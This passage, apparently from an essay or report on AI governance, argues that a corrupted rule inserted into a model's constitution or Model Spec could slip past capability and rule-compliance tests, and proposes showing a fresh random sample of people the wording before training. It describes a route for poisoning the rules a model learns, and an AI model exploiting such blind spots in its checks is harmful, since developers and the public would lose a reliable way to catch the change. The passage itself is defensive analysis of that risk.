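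As with false ratings, ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing the entire constitution changed how the model handled controversial questions but barely changed its scores in language and mathematics. Tests of whether a model follows its rules could also miss the problem. OpenAI's tests check models against the Model Spec, so a model that follows a corrupted rule in that document will pass.

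The developer could catch such a change by showing a new random sample of people the proposed wording and examples of how it would alter the model's answers before training on it. OpenAI did not do this in 2025. A second sample would be hard to corrupt in the same way, and it would also reveal honest mistakes in how the developer had interpreted the first.
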